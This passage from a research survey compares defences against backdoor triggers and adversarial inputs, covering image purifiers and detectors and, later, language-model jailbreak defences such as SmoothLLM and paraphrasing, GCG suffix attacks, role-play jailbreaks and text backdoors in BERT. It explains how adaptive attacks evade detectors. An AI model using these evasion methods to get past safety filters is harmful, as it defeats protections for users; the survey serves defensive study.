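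Those frameworks failed partly for technical reasons. An attacker has to calculate the gradient backwards through every denoising step. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The calculation also takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes the gradient different on every run. *DiffAttack* reports a successful attack on diffusion purification that addresses these problems.

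Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, question the earlier tests for a related reason. Researchers had often used attacks designed for adversarially trained classifiers, without knowing whether these were the strongest attacks on a purifier. Lee and Kim propose new testing guidelines and a purification method that they report is more robust.

The early results therefore overstated the protection, as they had for fixed transformations. But diffusion purification was still more robust than JPEG compression in the adaptive tests by Räber and colleagues.

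### Blurring before rebuilding

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces ZIP, which combines a fixed filter with a diffusion model. ZIP first blurs the image by averaging small blocks of pixels. It then starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, adjusting the picture so that a blurred copy would match the blurred input, which leaves the diffusion model mainly to supply the fine detail.

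Let A be the blur and A† the operation that enlarges the blurred image to its original size. Any image x is the sum of two parts,

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x,

where I leaves the image unchanged. The first part is what survives the blur and the second is the detail that the blur removes. If the input contains a trigger p, Shi and colleagues derive the purified image as

x₀ + A†Ap + δ,

where x₀ is the ideal clean image and δ is an error that a blur would remove. Whatever part of the trigger survives the blur therefore stays in the purified image.

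Averaging over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels cancels out a one-pixel checkerboard but leaves a solid 6 by 6 square unchanged if it covers nine whole blocks. In practice, ZIP relaxes the match to the blurred input towards the end, so the diffusion model may alter the square.

In Shi and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, ZIP lowered the ASR from nearly 100% to 5.5% for BadNets, 7.8% for Blended and 4.3% for PhysicalBA, the attack trained on transformed images. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The model correctly classified 79.1% of the triggered images for BadNets, 58.0% for Blended and 80.3% for PhysicalBA.

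Most of the reduction in ASR came from the blur. Blurring alone gave an average ASR of 8.6% and an average clean accuracy of 52.0%, compared with 5.9% and 77.2% for the full method. The diffusion model mainly made the blurred images recognisable again.

Enlarging the blocks helped only up to a point. Against Blended on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, blocks two pixels wide left the attack success rate at 26.1%. Blocks of four pixels cut it to 8.4%, and blocks of eight cut it only slightly further, to 7.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.0%.

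### A retest on ten triggers

Miah and Bi tested ZIP on a wider range of triggers, along with SampDetox, a method Yang, Jia and colleagues presented in *SampDetox* (2024). According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image to suppress faint triggers. It then measures structural similarity to locate visible triggers, adds much stronger noise where it finds them, and uses a diffusion model to restore the image.

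The third method in the comparison is Miah and Bi's own Lite-BD. It shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which restores detail. If the classifier's label has not changed, Lite-BD deletes one band of spatial frequencies at a time and checks whether any deletion changes the label. If none does, it treats the image as clean.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where every attack had an ASR of at least 99.7% without a defence. "Correct" is the share of triggered images that received their true label. LIRA and Poison-Ink use triggers that are hard to see.

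| Trigger | ZIP: ASR | ZIP: correct | SampDetox: ASR | SampDetox: correct | Lite-BD: ASR | Lite-BD: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 6 by 6 patch | 100% | 2.2% | 98.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 91.1% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 2.2% | 93.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| SIG | 92.0% | 7.9% | 30.7% | 30.9% | 35.6% | 42.8% |
| Low-frequency | 74.8% | 25.4% | 40.0% | 51.1% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| LIRA | 10.2% | 74.6% | 4.2% | 73.6% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
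| Blended | 6.4% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 64.8% | 2.3% | 83.8% |
| Poison-Ink | 5.7% | 82.8% | 4.6% | 75.3% | 14.8% | 77.9% |
| WaNet | 5.4% | 82.7% | 5.4% | 73.7% | 5.2% | 87.7% |
| TrojanNN | 4.7% | 78.6% | 5.4% | 70.2% | 7.2% | 80.6% |
| BppAttack | 4.7% | 83.2% | 4.4% | 76.9% | 1.3% | 90.3% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 87.9% | | 77.9% | | 88.2% | |

ZIP either nearly disabled a trigger or left most of its effect intact. The patch and the smooth low-frequency pattern survived, as Shi and colleagues' formula predicts. SIG fits the formula less well, because its ASR under ZIP was 92.0% even though Miah and Bi describe its trigger as high-frequency.

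Patch size probably matters a great deal. With a 3 by 3 patch, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 19.1% under ZIP, compared with 100% here. The two tests may also have used different ZIP settings, so size may not account for the whole gap. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models rebuild the larger patch. For ZIP, a simpler explanation, based on its formula, is that the blur never removes the patch.

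Lite-BD did best on CIFAR-10, but only because it uses more than one transformation. In a test on 1,000 images per attack, shrinking and enlarging alone cut the BadNets ASR to 4.0% but left SIG at 95.3% and the low-frequency trigger at 94.4%. Frequency filtering alone cut SIG to 3.2% but left BadNets at 98.2%.

Lite-BD's lead was smaller on other data, and on traffic signs it did worse than SampDetox, leaving the BadNets ASR at 54.4% compared with 24.2%. The diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox had an advantage there because they had trained on the same datasets as the test images, whereas Lite-BD's super-resolution network had not. Lite-BD was much faster, taking about 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

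Patches are also hard to remove outside image classification. *BadToken* (2025) attacks LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, and reports that patch triggers in particular kept enough of their features after ZIP to activate the backdoor. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way. More recently, *SemPurify* has extended the testing of purifiers to generative models and to CLIP-type encoders, which match images with text.

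### Triggers that look natural

A purifier makes an image more like those its generative model was trained on, but it cannot directly detect which parts an attacker added. In arguing for ZIP, Shi and colleagues assume that triggers are subtle and unlikely to appear in the diffusion model's training data. This is reasonable for coloured noise, but not for sunglasses on a face or a cup on a table, because a model that restores realistic detail would restore these objects too.

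BATT uses rotation as its trigger. A rotated photograph contains no foreign pattern, so masking or denoising is unlikely to turn it upright. In Chen and colleagues' tests, BATT's attack success rate was 100% after BDMAE and about 99% after ZIP. *BDFirewall* describes a smaller version of the problem, in which the black parts of a trigger lie on a black background and cannot be distinguished from the clean image.

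Many backdoor triggers survive purification better than most adversarial perturbations, which are faint and unlike natural detail. This difference comes from the size and appearance of the pattern, so a large adversarial patch that resembles a real object might also survive, even if no one has tampered with the model.

### Changing the inputs and the labels together

Chen and colleagues argue that purifiers and fixed filters face the same trade-off. Making BDMAE hide a larger share of each image lowered both the BadNets ASR and clean accuracy, as more padding had in ShrinkPad. Plots of the classifier's internal features showed that both fell because stronger settings moved the triggered images further from their original position but also moved the clean ones.

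They attribute the trade-off to the classifier's fixed labels. The model must still label a picture of a cat "cat" after the transformation, so the transformation must preserve the features the model uses to recognise cats.

Their defence, REFINE, removes this constraint by shuffling the labels. In one example, it relabels the backdoored model's "airplane" output as "cat" and its "automobile" output as "deer". A network similar to an autoencoder then learns to turn each cat image into one that the model classifies as "airplane". The network can therefore change the input drastically, producing images that a person would not recognise.

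The defender trains this network on unlabelled clean images and uses the backdoored model's own predictions as the correct answers. The training loss is

L = L_ce + λ · L_sup.

The first term penalises wrong answers after the shuffle. The second makes transformed images of the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike, and λ sets its weight. The backdoored model does not change.

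The table gives the ASR for BDMAE, ZIP and REFINE from the experiments in which Chen and colleagues also tested ShrinkPad. Adaptive-Patch is an attack designed to make triggered images harder to separate from clean ones inside the network.

| Attack | BDMAE, CIFAR-10 | ZIP, CIFAR-10 | REFINE, CIFAR-10 | BDMAE, ImageNet classes | ZIP, ImageNet classes | REFINE, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
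| BadNets | 3.2% | 19.1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Blended | 84.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| PhysicalBA | 3.8% | 25.2% | 1.7% | 9.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| BATT | 100% | 98.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 98.6% | 2.7% |
| Label-consistent | 4.6% | 90.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.3% | 78.5% | 0.8% | 69.4% | 94.6% | 1.5% |
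| *Clean accuracy* | 87.5–93.1% | 78.3–82.3% | 89.9–91.0% | 52.1–58.9% | 57.9–65.9% | 66.2–67.1% |

REFINE kept clean accuracy within 3 percentage points of the undefended model on CIFAR-10 and within 5 points on ImageNet. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.7%, even for the rotation trigger.

However, the ASR is misleading here. Suppose the attacker's label is "airplane" and the trigger survives completely. The backdoored model outputs "airplane", REFINE's shuffle changes this to "cat", and the attack counts as a failure even if the picture shows a dog. The shuffle alone therefore guarantees a low ASR for a trigger that still controls the model. Ruling this out requires the share of triggered images that receive their correct label, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

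The same problem affects their test of REFINE without the shuffle, where the ASR was 70.8% for BadNets and 99.5% for WaNet, compared with 0.7% and 0.9% for the full method. Part of that difference must come from the relabelling. The results without the shuffle still show that a network trained to preserve a backdoored model's answers can also preserve most triggers.

Some evidence suggests that REFINE actually removes triggers. In Chen and colleagues' figures for BadNets, clean and triggered images look very similar after transformation, and their features overlap inside the classifier. This makes removal plausible for BadNets but is weaker evidence for the other six attacks.

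Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and fine-tunes the backdoored model against a simulated copy of REFINE. The ASR under the real defence was about 1% on both datasets. They say this is because the defender can choose a different shuffle and train a different network, and the attacker cannot predict either. The low ASR is open to the same objection as before, and they acknowledge that a better adaptive attack might succeed.

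REFINE needs much more from the defender than ZIP or BDMAE. When it was trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, clean accuracy against BadNets fell from 91.2% to 78.0%. Training also requires the model's gradients. For a model available only through queries, Chen and colleagues trained a substitute to copy its confidence scores, then trained REFINE using the substitute. Clean accuracy on the original model was still 87.4% to 89.8%, with an ASR below 4% for all seven attacks. However, a service that returns only labels would not provide the scores needed to train the substitute.

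## Detectors that compare predictions before and after a transformation

A trigger that survives preprocessing may still reveal the attack, because several detectors compare the model's predictions before and after a transformation. Each detector works only if triggered images respond in a particular way, so its successes and failures are indirect evidence about how robust triggers are. Feature squeezing, a detector for adversarial examples, flags images whose predictions change too much, while STRIP and SCALE-UP flag those whose predictions change too little. TeCo flags images whose predictions are much more stable under some transformations than others.

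### STRIP: blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, start from a view close to Jin and colleagues' Remark 8. They argue that a camera cannot pick up small adversarial perturbations, whereas attackers make triggers large enough to survive changes in angle and lighting. Kurakin and colleagues' printed examples had already shown that some adversarial perturbations do survive a camera, but STRIP depends only on the argument about triggers. It works in four steps:

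1. Make N copies of the input and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the copies through the model and record the probability yₙᵢ that it gives to label i for copy n.
3. Compute the average entropy, H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.
4. Flag the input if H is below a threshold.

A copy contributes 0 bits of entropy if the model assigns all the probability to one label, and 1 bit if it splits the probability evenly between two. In one example, the researchers blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digits varied. When they added a small white square to the corner of the 8, the model predicted "7", the attacker's label, for every blend. If the model assigned all the probability to one label for two of the clean blends and split it evenly between two labels for the other two, H would be 0.5. H would be 0 if the model assigned all the probability to "7"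 for all four blends with the trigger.

The formula measures the model's confidence in its prediction for each blended copy, not whether the predictions agree. If the model gave one copy of an image the label 5 and another the label 3, each with probability 1, both would contribute zero even though the labels differ. For STRIP to work, blending must therefore lower the model's confidence on clean images as well as change the predicted label.

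The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, usually at the value that 1% of them fall below. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean entropies averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold was 0.28. With false alarms at 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, it missed 1.85% of digits with the white square, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the miss rate was always below 1%. In a further test on a small CIFAR-10 network, STRIP missed some triggered images, but the network no longer gave most of them the attacker's label.

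Faint triggers were not necessarily harder to detect. STRIP missed only 0.10% of images with a 90% transparent trigger, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It also separated clean images from those with a faint Hello Kitty picture, but by a small margin. The lowest prediction entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0024.

STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes. In one test, the trigger succeeded on 98.20% of images from seven chosen classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a cat image that contains the trigger with a ship image may therefore disable the trigger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has examples of them.

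### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Li and colleagues had found that brightening the grey pixels of a BadNets square did not weaken it. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't brighten it alone, so Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, brighten the whole image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they multiply every value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn and cap the results at 1. If C(x) is the label for image x and S is the set of multipliers, the score is

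SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / |S|.

SCALE-UP scores an image by the fraction of multipliers that leave its predicted label unchanged when applied to its pixel values. Suppose there are five multipliers. If a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" only when multiplied by 3, its score is 0.2. If a triggered copy keeps the attacker's label "airplane" for every multiplier except 11, its score is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 then flags only the triggered copy. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities.

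Guo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a triggered image keeps the attacker's label under any such multiplication as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far fewer images, so the experiments are better evidence. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It includes ShrinkPad, which the researchers used as a detector. The TUAP attack uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger.

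| Trigger | STRIP | ShrinkPad | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.969 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.816 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.918 |
| SSBA | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.945 |

STRIP, which blends inputs with other images, did no better than chance at detecting WaNet's warping and SSBA's faint patterns. SCALE-UP, which brightens inputs, detected both, so a trigger may be unusually stable under brightening but not under blending.

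TUAP, whose trigger began as an adversarial perturbation, had the lowest SCALE-UP score. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 0.763. Even after the model had learned the trigger well enough for an ASR of at least 98%, the trigger was harder to detect by its stability than a patch was. One attack is not enough for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that detection depends on the trigger's pattern as well as on the training.

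Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, explain two ways SCALE-UP can fail. Brightening an image can turn the area around a white trigger white, so that the trigger disappears. A clean image made up of black and white pixels hardly changes when brightened, so it may cause a false alarm. SCALE-UP may also miss backdoors that an attacker builds into the network's architecture. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports very similar scores with and without the trigger in a test on 20 images.

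Hou and colleagues multiply some of the model's parameters instead of the pixels, which requires access to the model. In backdoored models, this lowered confidence in the originally predicted label for clean images but not for triggered ones. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, multiplying by a large enough factor pushes any input towards the attacker's label. A triggered image may therefore keep its label even if the trigger isn't robust, because it already has the label that the multiplication pushes it towards. The same may be true of some brightened images.

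### TeCo: comparing many corruptions

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's label for a clean image tended to change at similar strengths of different corruptions, whereas its label for a triggered image withstood some corruptions and changed at low strengths of others. The paper's detector, TeCo, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. For each corruption, it records the lowest strength at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 values.

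With four corruptions, a clean image might change label at strengths 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.43. A triggered image might keep its label at every strength of three corruptions but change at strength 1 of the other. Its values would be 6, 6, 1 and 6, for a score of 2.17. A threshold of 1 would flag only the triggered image.

A trigger that survives every corruption has the values 6, 6, 6 and 6 and a score of 0, so TeCo would treat the image as clean. TeCo would therefore miss perfectly robust triggers, which are the easiest for STRIP to catch. A trigger that fails immediately under every corruption also scores 0, but almost any preprocessing would disable it.

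Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five datasets, with two networks per dataset. They left out one attack on the largest images because it required too much computation. TeCo's average AUC was 0.943, compared with about 0.69 for STRIP and 0.85 for a detector that looks for unusual frequencies. Its lowest AUC was 0.682, for BadNets on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. A varied set of corruptions worked better than corruptions of a single type, as one would expect if different triggers are vulnerable to different corruptions. With a threshold of 1, chosen without any clean data, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average.

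### Which assumption fits the results

STRIP's failures in these tests are the clearest evidence against the idea that triggers are always more stable than ordinary images. Its AUC was below 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network for the input-aware attack, and in six of ten for WaNet. In those cases, triggered images tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP assumes. STRIP's performance also depends on the network, since its AUC was 0.944 on the input-aware attack with a large vision transformer.

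The table compares STRIP's scores with how well the same kinds of trigger survived JPEG compression in tests by Xu, Yang and colleagues. Both teams based their attacks on BackdoorBench but trained separate models. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ASR after JPEG | STRIP, AUC | TeCo, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 86.7% | 0.973 | 0.939 |
| Blended | 66.3% | 0.726 | 0.935 |
| BadNets | 50.8% | 0.790 | 0.911 |
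| WaNet | 50.6% | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Input-aware | 7.2% | 0.283 | 0.905 |
| SSBA | 1.7% | 0.364 | 0.868 |

The attacks rank in nearly the same order by JPEG survival and by STRIP detection, so the triggers that survived compression were mostly the ones that STRIP could detect. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from six attacks and separate models. TeCo's scores vary much less, which favours its assumption that a trigger survives some transformations better than others. SSBA, for example, survived colour changes but failed under JPEG.

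More recent results are less favourable to TeCo. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on vision transformers in *DetectViT*. The three attacks in the table use patches optimised by the attacker, and BadCLIP targets a model that matches images with text. PatchProc, an earlier detector for vision transformers, alters the image patch by patch and looks for changes in the label.

| Detector | BadViT, AUC | TrojViT, AUC | BadCLIP, AUC |
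|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| PatchProc | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| DetectViT | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

TeCo may do badly here because an optimised patch survives nearly all the corruptions TeCo applies, which would give a low score, but this is conjecture. PatchProc's better results fit the earlier evidence that local triggers resist noise but fail when a defender disturbs their arrangement. DetectViT looks for unusual patterns in the transformer's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes, and does not transform the image. Huang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

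A detector can have a fairly high AUC and still raise many false alarms. TeCo caught 99.2% of the BadCLIP triggers but also flagged 39.5% of clean images. If 100 out of 100,000 incoming images carried a trigger, TeCo would catch about 99 of them and raise roughly 39,500 false alarms. TeCo was also slow, taking 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image, while SCALE-UP took less than a tenth of a second.

### Combining detection with label repair

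PhysicalBA, whose attacker trains on transformed images, shows most directly that a trigger built to defeat label repair can still be easy to detect. This training helped the trigger evade ShrinkPad, which relies on triggers being fragile and had an AUC of only 0.631 for PhysicalBA, compared with 0.951 for BadNets. It didn't help against STRIP and SCALE-UP, which rely on triggers being stable and caught PhysicalBA about as well as they caught BadNets.

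A defender could therefore combine the two approaches by rejecting images whose predictions are too stable under blending and classifying a compressed copy of each remaining image. In the JPEG comparison, STRIP would catch most images with the low-frequency trigger, and compression would disable most of the input-aware and SSBA triggers. The combination would work poorly against WaNet, because its trigger still worked in about half the images after JPEG compression and STRIP detected it worse than chance, although SCALE-UP and TeCo both detected it well. Compression would also lower accuracy on clean images.

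An attacker facing this combination may only need triggered images to be about as stable as clean ones. Their stability then won't stand out, and any preprocessing mild enough to leave most clean images correctly classified may leave the trigger working too. Whether attackers can match the stability of clean images therefore matters more than whether they can defeat a single detector.

### Triggers designed to evade detection

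Gao and colleagues tested an attack that made the entropies of clean and triggered images similar. It kept an ASR of 99.95% and a clean accuracy of 86.61%. They argued that a defender could still notice the tampering, because even clean images now had entropies above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten labels. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack that avoids this problem. The entropies of clean and triggered images were nearly identical and also resembled those of an untampered model. Clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%, and the ASR from 99.97% to 95.16%. For blending, at least, an attacker can come close to the required balance with modest losses in clean accuracy and ASR.

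An adaptive version of BadNets reduced SCALE-UP's AUC to 0.467. Guo and colleagues found that the adaptation also made the trigger much more vulnerable to random noise, and that noise with a magnitude below 0.3 sharply reduced the ASR. This supports the idea that evading a stability detector can make label repair easier. The usefulness of the noise depends on how much the defender needs. If 0.3 is a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, noise at that level is nearly four times as strong as the noise that made Li and colleagues' model misclassify most clean images.

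TeCo's results varied under adaptive attack. An adaptive version of SSBA on CIFAR-10 lowered TeCo's AUC from 0.868 to 0.591 while keeping an ASR of 91.7% and a clean accuracy of 89.8%. The same kind of attack left the AUC at 0.910 on traffic signs and 0.914 on CIFAR-100. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the largest fall in AUC, to 0.576, came with a clean accuracy of only 51.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that normal training on a trigger tends to make its robustness uneven, which would explain why evading TeCo often reduces clean accuracy or ASR, although the SSBA attack on CIFAR-10 kept both high.

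Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers which vary with the image or resist transformations can get past test-time checks. But the results for PhysicalBA suggest that resistance to transformations helps only against detectors that check for changed predictions.

### Newer detectors and adversarial examples

Some newer detectors look for both stability and instability. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduces TRACE, which changes the background and the objects in a picture separately. TRACE treats a detection as suspicious if it is unusually stable when the background changes but unusually unstable when the objects change. Brightening or blurring the whole picture cannot separate these effects. In image generators, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) looks for instability between successive steps of noise removal, though this checks the model's internal process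 and doesn't transform an input.

These newer detectors were developed for backdoors. Huang and colleagues suggest that their attention signals would also respond to adversarial examples, but all nine attacks in their comparisons are backdoors. The most direct evidence on both kinds of attack still comes from Jin and colleagues' model mutation test.

STRIP would probably miss a minimal adversarial perturbation, because blending the image with another would easily push it back across the decision boundary. It might catch an adversarial patch. Brown and colleagues designed their toaster sticker to work in many scenes, so it might survive blending, in which case the model would keep predicting "toaster" and STRIP would flag the image. Grosse and colleagues' stability test also flagged patterns found by searching clean models. Such a detector can therefore identify an input that dominates the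 model's prediction, but it cannot show that someone has tampered with the model.

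## Experiments on language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A defender can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without altering what it shows, but a word has no slightly different version, so text needs its own transformations. There are five main kinds:

- *Random character changes* replace or insert a small share of the characters, usually in several copies of the input.
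- *Paraphrasing* has a second language model reword the input.
- *Back-translation* translates the input into another language and back again.
- *Retokenisation* keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens than usual, such as "study" and "ing" instead of "studying".
- *Removal of unlikely words* deletes words that a language model rates as improbable in their context.

The nearest equivalent of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes an untampered model answer a harmful request it should refuse. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Most backdoor studies instead use classifiers, such as models that label film reviews positive or negative, so their ASRs are not directly comparable with those for jailbreaks.

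### Optimised suffixes

GCG, an automated attack from 2023, can jailbreak many models by adding a short string to the end of a harmful request. It searches for the string token by token, and the result usually looks like gibberish.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against adversarial suffixes by making N copies of the prompt, randomly changing q% of the characters in each, and collecting the model's answers. It returns one of the harmful answers if they are the majority, and one of the harmless answers otherwise. Without a defence, the GCG suffix attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%.

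To explain this, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Their Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, a single copy is safe about 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies is safe about 99% of the time. If k is 12, a single copy is safe only about 10% of the time, and the vote almost always fails. Voting therefore makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, as it did with noisy images.

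The changes also made ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that such changes can stop a model from understanding normal requests and proposes rewording the copies instead.

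In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the target answered.

| Model | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix, then paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
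| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without the suffix, so the defence could restore few refusals. Paraphrasing stopped 69 of 74 successful attacks on Vicuna, a destruction rate of 93%. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10 to 15%.

Retokenisation was a weaker defence. It cut the attack success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but on a fourth model, Falcon, the rate rose from 70% to 78%.

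The gap between static and adaptive attacks looked smaller for language models than for image classifiers. Robey and colleagues found that suffixes optimised against an approximation of their defence worked no better than ordinary ones. Jain and colleagues found a prompt that a known paraphraser turned back into an adversarial string, but they expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret. They estimated that optimising a text attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier.

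### Fluent jailbreaks

Recent evaluations have tested these defences on jailbreaks that contain no gibberish. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts use devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Four of the six models tested refused all 100 without any defence, so the table lists the other two and the average of all six.

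| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Random character changes (SmoothLLM) | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrasing and similar rewrites, with a vote | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Hiding 30% of the words and having the model fill them in | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Deleting the end of the prompt and checking the rest | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Rejecting improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

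None of the defences helped consistently. A role-play scenario keeps its meaning after a few spelling mistakes or a good paraphrase. These attacks were static, since the attackers had not designed the prompts around any defence, but they still evaded preprocessing.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that some defences make models less safe, citing the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. However, the filter for improbable text flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, so it cannot have caused the fall from 24% to 11% on the same model. If differences between runs caused that fall of 13 percentage points, they might also have caused the 14-point rise.

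*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports a similar failure for a model that takes both images and text. Against a defence that summarises five copies of each prompt and takes a vote, a suite of encoded jailbreaks still succeeded on 81% of the behaviours tested. Using ten copies gave 83%, which is not a significant difference.

Deleting parts of a prompt can still protect against jailbreaks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) compared defences against GCG and two other automated jailbreaks. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, gave the strongest protection but made the model much less helpful.

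### Deleting rare-word triggers

The simplest text backdoor uses a rare, meaningless word as its trigger. Such a word stands out in the same way a GCG suffix does, so the same defense may work against it.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens)),

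where P is the probability the model gives to token xₜ. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. ONION deletes each word in turn and computes

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 300, which drops to 190 when one word is gone. That word scores 110, and with a threshold of 100 ONION would remove it before classification.

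The main test used BERT, trained to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. ONION lowered the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It deleted the trigger word from 690 of 912 sentences, and the ASR on those was 18%. In the other 222, the word remained and the backdoor worked every time, even where ONION had deleted other words, so the defence was effective only when it removed the trigger itself.

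The loss of accuracy can be far larger. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), ONION reduced the attack success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 29.3%, but it also reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 56.2%, not much better than guessing between two labels.

ONION also has trouble when the trigger is a whole sentence because, as *RAP* (2021) explains, inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. *RAP* instead detects triggers by perturbing the words of an input, on the assumption that triggered texts are much more robust to this than clean ones. STRIP relies on the same assumption for images.

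### Rewording sentences that contain a trigger

A trigger can be a sentence structure instead of a word. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences to open with a subordinate clause, such as one starting with "when" or "because". This structure is rare in the training data. As with checkerboards in images, rarity made the trigger easier to learn. In a preliminary test of six structures, the rarest had an ASR of 96.9% and the most common had 88.9%.

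They compared this trigger with rare words and a fixed inserted sentence under three defences: ONION, back-translation through Chinese, and a paraphraser that rewrites every input in one very common structure. The table gives the ASR for BERT on SST-2, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (90.9%) | 100% (90.8%) | 98.2% (90.9%) |
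| ONION | 40.3% (90.0%) | 81.3% (89.1%) | 98.0% (89.8%) |
| Back-translation | 49.9% (84.8%) | 53.8% (84.5%) | 91.6% (80.6%) |
| Rewriting in a common structure | 58.3% (81.9%) | 66.4% (81.4%) | 62.0% (79.3%) |

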